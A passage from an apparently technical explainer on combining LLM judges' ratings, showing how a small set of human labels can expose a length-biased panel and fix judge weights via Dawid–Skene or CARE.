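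The organisers would need even fewer labels if they chose pairs on which a low-weighted judge disagrees with the panel. People would side with D in every such pair, so ten labels would be enough to reveal the problem. But these pairs are not a random sample, so the organisers shouldn't use them to estimate any judge's overall accuracy.

Using labels to anchor the weights is harder. One method fixes the answers to the labelled pairs and lets Dawid–Skene estimate the rest. With 20 labelled pairs and 80 unlabelled ones, the estimates improve only to about 88% for A, B and C and 71% for D, and the panel still chooses the longer answer in all 80 unlabelled pairs. The unlabelled pairs outweigh the labelled ones, and adding more unlabelled pairs would make this worse.

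The same 20 labels work much better as a small exam for the judges. If A, B and C each get 13 right and D gets all 20, the smoothed weights are 0.56 for each of the first three and 3.04 for D. D then outvotes the other three together, and the panel matches people on every pair. A 20-item exam would be far too short to rank judges of similar quality, but the difference here is very large.

Once a method such as CARE has separated quality from shared biases, a few human ratings can also identify which factor is quality. For yes-or-no judgments, Zhao and colleagues suggest using labelled examples to confirm which hidden group contains the good outputs. This uses the labels only to identify the factor or group, while the unlabelled ratings supply the weights. The approach works only if CARE has separated length from quality, so the organisers still need some held-out labels to test the final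 panel.
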